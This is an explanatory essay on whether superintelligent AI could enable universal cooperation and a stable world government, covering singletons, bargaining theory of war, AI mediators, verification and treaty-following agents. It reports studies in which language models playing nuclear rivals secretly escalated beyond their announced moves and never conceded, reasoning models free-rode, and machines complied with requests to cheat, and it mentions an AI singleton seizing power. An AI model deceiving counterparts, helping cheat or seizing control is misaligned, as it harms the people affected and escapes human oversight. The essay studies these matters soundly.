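# Whether superintelligent machines could make universal cooperation and a stable world government achievable

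## What is claimed, and what the terms mean

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) believe that a machine far more capable than people could reconcile human interests, end war and make a lasting world government possible. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the philosopher Émile Torres have each made proposals along these lines. Other writers reply that central control, whether by people or machines, would still meet resistance and rebellion, or would last only as a tyranny. Immanuel Kant expressed that fear about a world ruler in 1795, and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz revived it in 1979. Both were writing about human governments.

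People asked whether peace needs a common ruler long before AI. Dante argued in the fourteenth century that a monarch who possessed the whole earth would have nothing left to covet, and could therefore keep lesser kings content within their borders (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *World Government*, 2006). The modern hope is similar, except that a machine would take the monarch's place.

### The machine

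Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a human. A superintelligence is a machine that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking, including strategy and persuasion. Those two abilities matter most for politics, because a machine that surpassed every mathematician but negotiated no better than an average ambassador would not provide a new way to end a war. Forecasters often discuss getting from AGI to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, which is very fast progress that results when AI systems do the work of improving AI.

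An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its designers or principals intended, where a principal is a person or body on whose behalf the system acts. This definition does not specify whose goals those are, so a superintelligence that served one country's military leadership could be perfectly aligned and still be a mortal danger to everyone else. Making a machine serve humanity as a whole therefore requires both alignment and an account of how to combine the goals of people who disagree.

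### World government, global governance and the singleton

A world government, which has never existed, is one political authority with final power to make and enforce law over all people and territories. The international lawyer Richard Falk, as cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought it would need at least four things: compulsory third-party settlement of all disputes according to law, complete disarmament of states and regional blocs, a global legislature with the means to enforce its laws, and some form of centralised leadership.

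Global governance, unlike world government, does exist. It consists of the treaties, agencies and official networks through which states manage shared problems. Anne-Marie Slaughter, who favours governing through such networks, describes it as "collective organization and regulation without coercion". A state that breaks a treaty may lose trade or damage its reputation, but no higher authority can compel it to comply.

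Writers have used "federation" for two different arrangements. Kant meant a league of states that would protect each member's freedom without seeking any power like that of a state. Its members would stay sovereign, so it would not be a world government. Twentieth-century world federalists wanted a world government in which member states would be in charge of local and national affairs and a federal level would be in charge of global ones, especially weapons.

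In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) introduced a term broader than any of these, the singleton, which is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers would include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. So could a friendly superintelligent machine, if no other entity were powerful enough to threaten it or thwart its plans.

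A singleton does not need a government in the ordinary sense. Bostrom imagines a moral code that tells its followers to favor one another. Once enough people follow the code and can check who else does, outsiders gain by joining, and it spreads until everyone follows it. He would count the result as a singleton if the code were detailed enough to coordinate what the whole world does. The EA Forum's short definition requires only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent.

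Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would share the usual faults of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity, lack of imagination, and a tendency to micromanage and expand their own powers. A machine singleton might do little besides keep the peace, so that its subjects hardly noticed it from day to day, and it might leave room for an enormous variety of people and groups with their own aims. The definition allows for such light government but gives no reason to expect it, and Bostrom says that some singletons would have the usual bureaucratic faults.

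All singletons can solve global coordination problems, which is why one word covers them. In these problems, parties acting separately produce a result that nearly all of them would rather avoid. Bostrom's chief example is an arms race. He also mentions a race to colonise space that uses up resources everyone could have shared, one state or elite seizing a decisive technological lead, and evolutionary pressures that push a population toward a dreadful outcome.

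A singleton also concentrates risk. When an ordinary state adopts a ruinous economic system, rivals overtake it, some of its people emigrate, and better ideas arrive from abroad. A bad singleton would have no such outside influences to correct it. The term covers both good and bad singletons. According to LessWrong's *Singleton*, an entry in a community wiki, an AGI that had gone through an intelligence explosion could form one, and could also obliterate civilisation on coming to power.

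Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. One of his reasons was that political units have long been growing, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and multinational bodies. Another was that technologies such as reliable lie detection would help a central power, though he noted that cryptography might do the opposite. The historical trend is weak evidence for the final step, because earlier political units grew while they still had outside competitors, and a singleton would have none.

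A singleton can by definition prevent any threat to its supremacy, so it cannot fall to a rebellion that it has the will to stop. Such a rebellion might well bring down a world government in the plain legal sense. Calling a particular world government a singleton therefore does not show that it would last, because its power to prevent threats is what is in dispute.

### Two ancestors of the argument

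The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or in league with others. Because everyone can hope to win, people fight for gain, safety and reputation. Even those who would happily live within modest bounds are drawn in by fear, because the surest protection against a neighbour who may attack is to overpower him first. Promises do not help, since "covenants, without the sword, are but words", and each side will rely on its own strength if no power stands over both. Hobbes's remedy was for everyone to agree with everyone else to hand their strength to one man or one assembly, which would keep order through fear of punishment. He saw that kings faced each other in the same way, "in the state and posture of gladiators", but he did not call for a ruler over them. He wrote that states protect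 the industry of their subjects, so hostility between states does not bring the misery that individuals suffer without a ruler.

After August 1945, that last step looked far less safe. Albert Einstein, in remarks Time magazine printed that year, called war inevitable as long as sovereign nations had great power. He wanted the secret of the atomic bomb entrusted to a world government with the United States and the Soviet Union among its founders. In October he joined Senator J. William Fulbright, the novelist Thomas Mann and others in calling for a "Federal Constitution of the World", according to PeaceVoice's *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, in a 1946 article quoted by Common Dreams, agreed that permanent peace was impossible without world government. The United World Federalists, founded in 1947, campaigned to turn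 the United Nations into a federation with power over armaments, while Clarence Streit's Atlantic Union Committee preferred to begin with democracies alone. Soviet leaders rejected the Western plans as attempts to impose American capitalism on the world, and their opposition made a universal federation unachievable.

Hobbes allowed that a sovereign can arise by agreement or by conquest, and the writers of 1945 were split between the two. The federalists wanted a world government formed by consent, while Russell (1945), in *The Bomb and Civilization*, hoped that after the next world war one power would be strong enough to establish "a peaceful hegemony" over everybody else.

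### Cooperation without government, and government without cooperation

Universal cooperation means that all major parties act on agreements that leave each better off than conflict would. It is distinct from world government, since a world could have either without the other.

The world could have universal cooperation without a world government. Suppose today's states survive, each with machine advisers that search for bargains and check that the other side keeps them. The states cut their arsenals, divide the fisheries and settle their borders. No authority stands above them, and any state may withdraw from an agreement, but none does because each would lose more by leaving than it could gain.

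Suppose one power has won a third world war, rules the planet by superior arms, and makes and enforces law for everyone. The conquered peoples have not agreed to any of this, and many of them still fight whenever they see a chance. This is a world government without universal cooperation, and Russell's hegemony could have turned out this way.

Universal cooperation could weaken the case for a world government. Hobbes wanted a power that could enforce promises because he thought promises were worthless without one. If machines could make states' promises reliable, this reason for a world government would no longer hold. Its supporters would then have to appeal to dangers that agreements between states cannot address, such as small groups that have terrible weapons and are not party to the agreements. Falk reached a similar position by an argument that did not involve machines. He thought humane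 governance was both more likely and more desirable without a world government than with one.

### The argument in six premises

Set out in full, the case for a stable and acceptable world government under superintelligence needs six premises.

1. A superintelligence could remove the main causes of conflict.
2. Human interests are compatible enough for one programme to serve them.
3. A route leads from today's states to one authority.
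4. That authority would keep its purposes.
5. Rebellion would not undo it.
6. Its rule would be legitimate, meaning that people would have good reason to accept its right to govern beyond their inability to resist.

Universal cooperation requires only the first premise and a mild form of the second. In the mild form, each major party must prefer some deal to fighting. People can meet that condition while disagreeing deeply about religion or justice, as neighbours often do. A government that legislates for everyone needs the strong form of that premise, because it has to choose one policy even on matters that the parties to a treaty could leave alone.

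The argument also needs all six premises to be true, which is less likely than any one of them being true. If each had an 80 per cent chance and the six were independent, the chance that all were true would be about 26 per cent. They are not really independent, because some machine abilities would affect several premises at once. A machine with extraordinary powers of persuasion would make the third and fifth premises easier to believe, since it could persuade states to unite and rebels to stop fighting. The same powers would make the sixth harder to believe, because consent that a ruler has manufactured is poor evidence of its right to rule.

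"Achievable" can mean three things. A world government is possible in principle if nothing in human nature or the structure of conflict rules it out, which is the subject of the first two premises. It is reachable from here if actual governments and companies, with the motives they have, could take each step towards it, as the third premise requires. It is stable if neither its own corruption nor its enemies would bring it down, which depends on the fourth and fifth premises. Legitimacy is a separate matter, but it affects stability because people who deny a ruler's right to govern have a motive to rebel.

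Rousseau kept these senses apart in judging the Abbé de Saint-Pierre's 1713 plan for a league of European princes. He thought the plan perfectly rational, and wrote that if Europe realised it "for a single day" it would last forever. But he also thought that only a revolution could bring such a federation about, and that this might do more harm at once than the league would prevent for ages, so he doubted whether anyone should attempt it. Einstein, in a 1947 article reproduced in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), held that world government was certain to come in time, and that the only open question was how much harm would be done in getting there. He worried more about its stability: he would have denied members the right to secede, and he accepted that this created a risk of civil war.

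All six premises concern a machine that does not yet exist, though AI is moving quickly. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, and that two organisations endorsed the proof the next day. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, out the same month, is the company's first released model to meet its "High" threshold for self-improvement, which Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) explains as the capacity to contribute to improving AI systems. But current systems still make basic errors in projects with many steps, and none has developed its own successor without people, according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*. Naam's *The Most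 Important Charts in AI are Wrong* says data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks and well-known forecasts suggest.

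## Why rivals fail to cooperate, and what greater intelligence would change

The first premise of the argument is that a superintelligence could remove the main causes of conflict. Hobbes traced conflict to the lack of a power that could keep everyone in order, and Waltz applied the same idea to states, arguing that they fight because nothing prevents them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon replied that this does not solve the main puzzle of why governments fight when they could settle. Even the winner of a war loses lives and money. If both governments can foresee those losses, they could agree on roughly the terms that a war would produce without fighting.

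Fearon asked whether two governments that reasoned well and suffered the full losses of war could still end up fighting. He set aside irrational leaders, and leaders who profit from wars while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, although he thought both important in practice. His question matters for superintelligence because if wars came only from bad reasoning, good enough reasoning would end them. A leader who profits from war is a separate problem, since he has made no mistake that a machine could correct.

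### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a province worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would suffer losses of 10 from the fighting. If they fight, A expects 60 − 10 = 50 and B expects 40 − 10 = 30. A will accept any share above 50. B will accept any division that leaves it more than 30, so A's share must stay below 70. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both sides than war.

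These shares form the bargaining range, the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. In general, if the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range for A's share runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width equals the combined cost of the war. The range therefore exists whatever the odds, as long as fighting costs something, the sides can divide the prize, and neither likes to gamble. Fearon doubted that many leaders have liked to gamble in this way, with Hitler as a possible exception.

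Rational rivals therefore have something to agree on even without help from machines. Fearon found three reasons they might still fail to agree: private information they have reason to misrepresent, promises they cannot rely on, and goods they cannot divide.

### Secrets and bluffs

Suppose A and B each believe they would win with probability 0.75. Each then expects 75 − 10 = 65 from war and refuses anything less. Their demands add up to 130, but there is only 100 to share, so no deal can satisfy both.

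Governments can disagree in this way because war is complicated and their analysts draw different conclusions from the same facts. They can also disagree because each knows things the other does not, such as how well its troops would fight. Fearon argues that only the second cause could explain a disagreement between perfectly rational states, since they would arrive at the same odds if they had the same facts.

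A superintelligence could greatly reduce honest errors of analysis, and some evidence suggests that these are common. If secrets about strength caused most disagreements, a government that met unexpected firmness in a crisis should conclude that its enemy was stronger than it had thought. Fearon did not know of a single clear instance of a government doing so. Machines that gave both governments the same sober estimate might therefore prevent some wars, if both believed it.

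Disagreements caused by secret knowledge are harder to resolve. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a 50 percent chance. The Japanese were better informed, because their intelligence service understood Russian weaknesses in the region and they knew how much a decade of reform had improved their army. They might have won concessions by sharing what they knew, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about Japanese troops, and revealing the war plan would have made it less likely to work.

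A government can also misjudge how much its opponent minds fighting. In the earlier example of the province that A would win with probability 0.6, suppose A thinks B's losses from war are equally likely to be 5 or 25. B will accept a demand of 65 in either case, but a demand of 85 only if its losses would be 25. Demanding 65 gets A 65 for certain. Demanding 85 gets A 85 half the time and a war worth 50 to it the other half, for an average of 67.5. A rational A therefore demands 85 and accepts an even chance of war.

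B cannot solve this by telling A how much a war would hurt it, because B would claim to be ready for war whichever figure was true. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To convince a rival, a government has to do something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising its army, which can itself bring on the war.

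If a machine could work out from B's budgets, messages and past conduct how much B would really lose by fighting, A could demand exactly as much as B would concede, and there would be no war. But that demand would leave B no better off than fighting would, so B would use its own machines to hide the evidence and plant false signs. Two superintelligent rivals would have fewer secrets from each other only if intelligence improves detection more than concealment, and nobody knows whether it does. Strength may also become harder to judge, because satellites can photograph tanks but not what a rival's newest AI system can do.

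Better information does not always bring peace, either. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) points out that Britain moved closer to war in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler, because it saw that no concession it was willing to make would satisfy him. He also cites figures showing that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Fighters usually learn each other's strength and resolve within a few years, so something other than ignorance must have kept them fighting.

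### Why a cleverer negotiation would not be enough

Even a superintelligent mediator would face a limit in designing negotiations where nobody gains by lying. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, the economists Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered one seller and one buyer of a single object. Each privately knows what the object is worth to them, the two values are independent, and neither side can be sure beforehand that a trade would be worthwhile. The economists proved that, without outside money, no set of rules can simultaneously ensure a trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, make honesty each side's best policy, and leave neither side worse off, on average, for taking part.

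Suppose a seller values an object at 50 and a buyer values it at 80. To stop the buyer from understating its value, the rules can set the buyer's price at the seller's 50, which the buyer's own statement does not affect. To stop the seller from overstating, they can set the seller's payment at the buyer's 80. Both sides are then honest and the trade goes through, but an outsider has to supply the missing 30. Without that money, at least one side gains by misstating its value, and some worthwhile trades fail.

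Intelligence alone does not avoid the theorem's result, because the proof already assumes that both sides reason perfectly and covers every possible set of rules. A superintelligence could help only by changing the conditions, for example by reading both valuations or by paying the subsidy itself. Economists have found other conditions under which the result fails. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists markets with very many buyers and sellers, and some cases in which the gains are large and an uninformed third party absorbs the deficit. Garratt and Pycia show that two parties can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if their wealth affects how they value the object strongly enough. The losses are also limited in many cases. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, calculates that secrecy destroys at most half of the possible gains when the median seller's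 cost is below the median buyer's value.

In war, a peace deal takes the place of the trade. The theorem applies most strongly when the odds of victory are themselves secret, because then nobody can be sure which deals both sides would accept. If A and B agree that A has a 0.6 chance of winning, both would do better by giving A a share of 60 than by fighting, whatever their costs, and a mediator could propose that split without learning any secrets. A might still refuse it in the hope of getting 85. Fearon, drawing on the theorem, suggested that secrets do more harm when the bargaining range is narrow.

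### Promises that will not hold

A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one side cannot trust the other to keep it later. This can happen even when neither side has secrets.

Suppose that two rivals, A and B, must divide 100 this year and another 100 next year. The winner of a war now would take both amounts, but each side would lose 10 from the fighting. A would win today with probability 0.8, but B is growing stronger, and next year A's chance will be only 0.2. If A attacks now, it expects 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150. If A keeps the peace, B can give it at most 100 this year. Next year B could expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from a war, so it will insist on at least 70, leaving A at most 30. Peace therefore gives A at most 130, so A attacks.

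B would much prefer to avoid this war, from which it expects only 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30. If B let A have 80 in each year, A would get 160 in total and B would get 40, and both would do better than by fighting. But next year B will be strong enough to demand 70, and A has no reason to believe that B will settle for 20. As Fearon puts it, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, rather than a later attack.

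He saw something like this in 1914. German leaders were willing to risk a general war partly because Russian power was rising. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid an attack, but once stronger, it would have been tempted to press its advantage there. He believed this fear probably combined with bluffs and miscalculation to cause the war, rather than causing it alone.

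Powell worked out a general condition for such wars. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the surplus that peace would save. In the example, B could secure 30 by fighting now and 70 by fighting next year, a gain of 40, while peace saves only the 20 that the two sides together would lose in a war. If A's chance had fallen only to 0.5, B could have secured just 40 next year, leaving A up to 160 from peace, and A would not have attacked.

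A large advantage for whoever strikes first can also rule out every stable deal. Suppose A would win a single prize of 100 with probability 0.75 if it attacked and 0.45 if B attacked, with each side again losing 10 by fighting. A needs at least 65 to hold back. B would win with probability 0.55 by attacking, so it needs 45. Together they need 110, which is more than the prize is worth. Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not help, because the side that is betrayed may not survive to retaliate. He thought that such extreme cases were rare, and that first-strike advantages more often make other problems worse by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept.

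Superintelligent advisers would see these dangers early and might find ways to reduce them. For example, B could give up some of the sources of its future strength. Fearon notes that European powers sometimes did something similar by letting rivals take compensating territory. But B would be tempted to break its word next year because of its stronger position, and a more intelligent B would only see the advantage more clearly. A needs a promise that B cannot break, and the next section covers whether machines could supply one.

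### How fast AI progress could make war more likely

Economic growth usually shifts power between states over decades, but AI could shift it much faster. In an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might become an overwhelming military advantage before the lagging country could catch up. That country's government would then be in A's position, strong enough to act today but knowing that later it would have to accept whatever its rival offered.

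A fast shift in power also leaves the rising side with little to offer. If power shifts slowly, the rising side can concede much of what is in dispute while it is still weak, to compensate its rival for what it will take later, but if the shift happens within a year, it can offer only a year's worth of concessions.

Whether a side attacks also depends on how much it would lose by fighting. If war in the two-year example took 30 from each side instead of 10, A would expect 130 from attacking and could have up to 150 from peace, so it would not attack. Nuclear weapons help to keep the peace between great powers by making war between them very destructive. Sabotaging a rival's computers might seem to carry much less risk of harm to the attacker, so a much smaller shift in power would be enough to make it tempting.

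Secrecy makes this worse because a government that wrongly believes its rival is about to pull ahead has the same motive to attack as one that is right, and it would not believe the rival's denials. An arms race can also itself cause war. Powell points out that a state may choose to fight if deterring its rival indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove the threat.

This reasoning comes from simple models, and Fearon noted of earlier cases that worry about a rising rival is seldom enough to start a war on its own. It does point to a timing problem in the first premise. A superintelligence might one day settle disputes between states, but it could not help them while they raced to build it, and those years could be among the most dangerous.

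### Things that cannot be shared

Some disputes concern something that only one side can have. The Franco-Prussian War, for instance, grew out of a quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon accepted that indivisible goods could in principle cause war between rational states, but he found the explanation unconvincing because governments can nearly always add something else to the bargain. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Mafia families have apparently drawn lots for construction contracts to avoid killing each other over them.

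Greater intelligence would probably help most in finding deals that suit both sides. A good mediator looks for such deals by combining money, territory, trade and guarantees, and a machine could search through far more combinations than any diplomat.

Powell argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Suppose that the province worth 100 cannot be divided. War gives it to A with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 in the fighting. Drawing lots with the same odds avoids those losses, so it is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, compared with 50 and 30 from war. Both should prefer the draw, but however the lottery is designed, the loser can still fight afterwards.

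The argument depends on both sides being willing to draw lots. Powell cites Hassner's finding that people often regard sacred places as indivisible, and can come to see land that way as a dispute over it drags on. Someone who thinks it wicked to gamble with a holy city would refuse whatever the terms, so this kind of dispute belongs with conflicts over ultimate values.

### Free-riding

Universal cooperation would also face a free-rider problem, because it would involve many parties. A public good, such as a stable climate, benefits everyone, including free-riders, who leave others to pay for it.

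Economists study this with a simple game. Each of *N* players starts with *e* tokens and puts *c* of them into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor α, which is greater than 1 but less than *N*, and the players share it equally. A player ends up with *e* − *c* + α × (total contributions) / *N*.

When seven players have 20 tokens each, and the pot is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally, each token given returns only about 0.23 to the person who gave it. Each player therefore earns more by giving less, whatever the others do. If everyone gives everything, each player ends up with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody gives. But a player who gives nothing while the other six give everything gets about 47.

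A more intelligent player would do this calculation faster but get the same answer. Groups of people often sustain cooperation by punishing free-riders, but punishing leaves the punisher worse off, so everyone would prefer that someone else did it. Cheap monitoring by machines could make free-riders easier to identify, but someone would still have to act against them.

### Do more capable agents cooperate more?

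Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, fall far short of superintelligence, but they allow a partial test of whether more capable agents cooperate more. Researchers can put models of different ability in the same situation and compare what they do.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven copies of a model play the public goods game just described for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent chose between an institution whose members could reward and punish one another and one that allowed neither. An agent could spend one token to punish another, who then lost three. The agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round, so they could not build reputations. The researchers compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer.

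| Model | Tokens given, out of 20 | Free-riders (gave 5 or fewer) | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary models** | | | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| **Reasoning models** | | | |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
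| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

Each agent gets 20 extra tokens for rewards and punishments, so each would receive 52 tokens if everyone cooperated fully and 40 if no one contributed. In the earlier experiment that this one was based on, people gave 18.3 tokens on average. All four ordinary models gave more than any reasoning model.

At higher reasoning-effort settings, o3-mini gave more but earned less. At the highest setting, it earned less than if every agent had given nothing, probably because its agents punished one another so much. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compares reasoning and ordinary models in several other games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and reports that groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and gained less over repeated rounds.

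A model that gives nothing in this game has correctly worked out what benefits an individual player, but that does not show that reasoning makes models selfish in general. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not give the agents a goal, so the reasoning models may have defaulted to maximising their own tokens. A model that aimed to help the group could use the same skill to do so. The experiment also used small groups of identical models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

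Greater capability has helped cooperation more in experiments where agents share a resource. In 2024 Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents fish the same lake. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a version in which the lake holds up to 100 units of fish. Each round the agents privately choose their catches, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to that limit. The lake collapses if it falls below 5 units, and a run lasts at most 12 rounds. A group that takes 50 units a round can go on indefinitely. If it takes 60, the lake refills only to 80, then to 40, and is empty in the third round.

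Most groups in the original study destroyed the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of these failures to the agents' inability to think through the long-term effects of fishing, and *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that larger commercial models sustained the fish stock more often. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the original study also tried telling the agents the level of fishing that would shrink the stock if everyone exceeded it. This gave them a piece of reasoning they might not do for themselves.

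In the fishing game, a selfish player who looks ahead has some reason to hold back, because each fisher does better over time if the lake survives. In the public goods game, looking ahead gives a selfish player no comparable reason to contribute, unless it expects its behaviour to change what the others do. Greater intelligence should therefore help when cooperation fails because agents are short-sighted, but do little when it fails because of their incentives. The evidence does not fit this perfectly, since *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites work in which capable models failed to coordinate even when doing so required no sacrifice.

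GovSim's successors change the conditions rather than only testing stronger models. *Theory of Scene* removes the discussion between rounds and the hint. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varies the relationships between agents in groups of three and five, with five runs for each arrangement. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gives one agent the right to seize everything left in the pool, which is closer to real politics than a lake whose users all have equal rights. These settings are still much simpler than a negotiation between states, and none of the groups contained anything like a superintelligence.

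Crises between armed states are a harsher test. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. They played some games against each other and others against copies of themselves. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and accidents sometimes made them more violent than the model had intended.

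At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks happened three times, and two of those were accidental escalations from a lesser action. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks. Deadlines changed behaviour a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all of its open-ended games against the other models and rarely used nuclear weapons in them, but in games with a fixed end it used them every time and won 75 per cent.

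The models were capable strategists in some respects. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but in most of its more violent moves it went further than it had announced. When two copies of Claude played each other, each found the other highly credible, yet they reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. Believing the other's threats made neither more cautious. In the games about a rising and a declining power, the models always argued for acting before the balance shifted, as the theory of preventive war predicts. This is weak evidence for the theory, because the instructions told at least one player that its opportunity might not come again.

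Payne warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. The scoring also pushed the players towards escalation, because the side that escalated further gained territory, one side's gain was always the other's loss, and a big enough lead won the game. In Fearon's account, rivals have a reason to settle because peace saves something they can share. The game's rules left the models very little to share, so their refusal to make concessions is better evidence of how they behave in a contest that one side must win than of whether they could find a peaceful bargain.

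## Agreements that machines could negotiate, verify and enforce

The rivals in the last section failed to reach deals that both preferred to war, because neither could trust the other's claims or promises. Hobbes's solution to such distrust was a common ruler. Different machines might each solve part of the problem instead. A neutral system could find the deal, inspection equipment could show whether each side was keeping it, and the AI agents that carry out a state's orders could refuse to break it. If all three worked, states could cooperate and stay sovereign.

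### Intermediaries that keep secrets

Some of the most detailed designs are in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Each party would have an AI delegate that learns what the party wants by reading its documents and asking it questions. The delegates would negotiate through a neutral mediator, which could receive private information from both sides without passing it on. The mediator would look for deals that both parties would like and reveal only those.

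A companion design is meant to let a government prove a fact to a rival without showing the rival its files. The two governments appoint an AI auditor and agree on the questions it must answer. The auditor goes through the files and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It then reports its answers to both governments, along with how sure it is that nobody withheld or distorted the evidence, and deletes its copy of the files.

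Japan could have let such an auditor study its war plan in 1904 and tell the Russians only that Japan's chances of winning were about even. The Russians would have had to trust the auditor's judgement, and the Japanese would have had to trust it to keep the plan secret.

Some claims, such as how many losses a government would bear before giving in, leave little evidence to audit. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still applies to these claims, and Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator. It aims only for a system where lying seldom helps much, or where a party cannot easily tell when lying would help.

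Forethought also proposes AI arbitrators to rule on whether someone has broken a deal. The parties could pay deposits in advance, which the system would release or withhold according to the ruling. A deposit deters a party only if it is worth more than what that party would gain by breaking the deal, so deposits suit commerce better than a contest whose winner could dominate the loser.

Machines are not yet ready to negotiate, verify or enforce agreements between great powers. Forethought says that today's systems lack the security and verifiable neutrality needed for high-stakes uses, and suggests practising on small matters such as office temperature.

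### What inspectors could check

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from an Oxford project, examines which AI agreements states could verify. Even under pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics, it concludes that many agreements look verifiable without speculative advances. Existing hardware would be enough for some, while others would need large investments in new equipment.

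With a serious effort, it could become possible within a few years to verify compliance with rules about developing and running AI in data centres. In one scheme, states would install special-purpose verification hardware in their data centres and build another data centre, inspected by both sides, that could analyse sensitive data without exposing it.

Harack and colleagues were much less hopeful about AI in mobile devices, especially weapons. Detailed rules for such devices would face severe political obstacles, presumably because few governments would let a rival look inside their drones. Inspectors would therefore probably find it easier to check how a state trains a powerful system than how it uses one on a battlefield.

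Verified limits could prevent some wars even if no state could make a binding promise about its future demands. In the two-year example, A attacked because its chance of winning was about to fall to 0.2. If a treaty limited B's build-up so that A's chance next year stayed above 0.4, A could do better by keeping the peace than by attacking.

The inspectors would have to catch a breach while A could still respond. They might have years if the breach were a new missile force, but only months in an intelligence explosion.

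### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Limits on arms restrict what a state can do, but a state may also need to promise how it will use the power it has. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on international law, proposes that states use AI agents that carry out instructions except where doing so would breach a named treaty. An agent here is an AI system that can pursue a difficult goal with little supervision.

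The argument starts from the opposite kind of agent, one that is loyal to its government and indifferent to the law. Such an agent might break a treaty whenever this seemed to help its government, even without orders. Other states could not tell whether the government had ordered the breach and would tend to assume that it had. Even a government that intended to comply would have trouble proving that intention.

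Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, leak them to the press, or worry about prosecution, but an AI agent has no career or foreign bank account to lose. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which people got machines to cheat for them without giving explicit instructions. Machines also complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did.

In a simple version of the proposal, a treaty-following agent would check each goal and each planned action before going ahead:

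1. It identifies treaty provisions that might apply and considers the plausible readings of them.
2. If the text is unclear, it consults other relevant law or the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty.
3. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach.
4. If the risk is higher than the treaty allows, it refuses, and may suggest a lawful alternative.

Suppose B's army depends on such agents, and a treaty gives A 80 next year. B might still want to demand 70 for itself, but its agents would refuse to fight for that share, so the demand would carry no threat. *Treaty-Following AI* makes a similar case for deals in which a country that leads in AI agrees to share the benefits. A lagging country may fear that the leader will break the agreement once the gap has grown. If the leader's agents refused to help break it, the promise could become nearly irrevocable. Treaties might also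 need fewer intrusive inspections, which have hampered arms control because they can expose military secrets.

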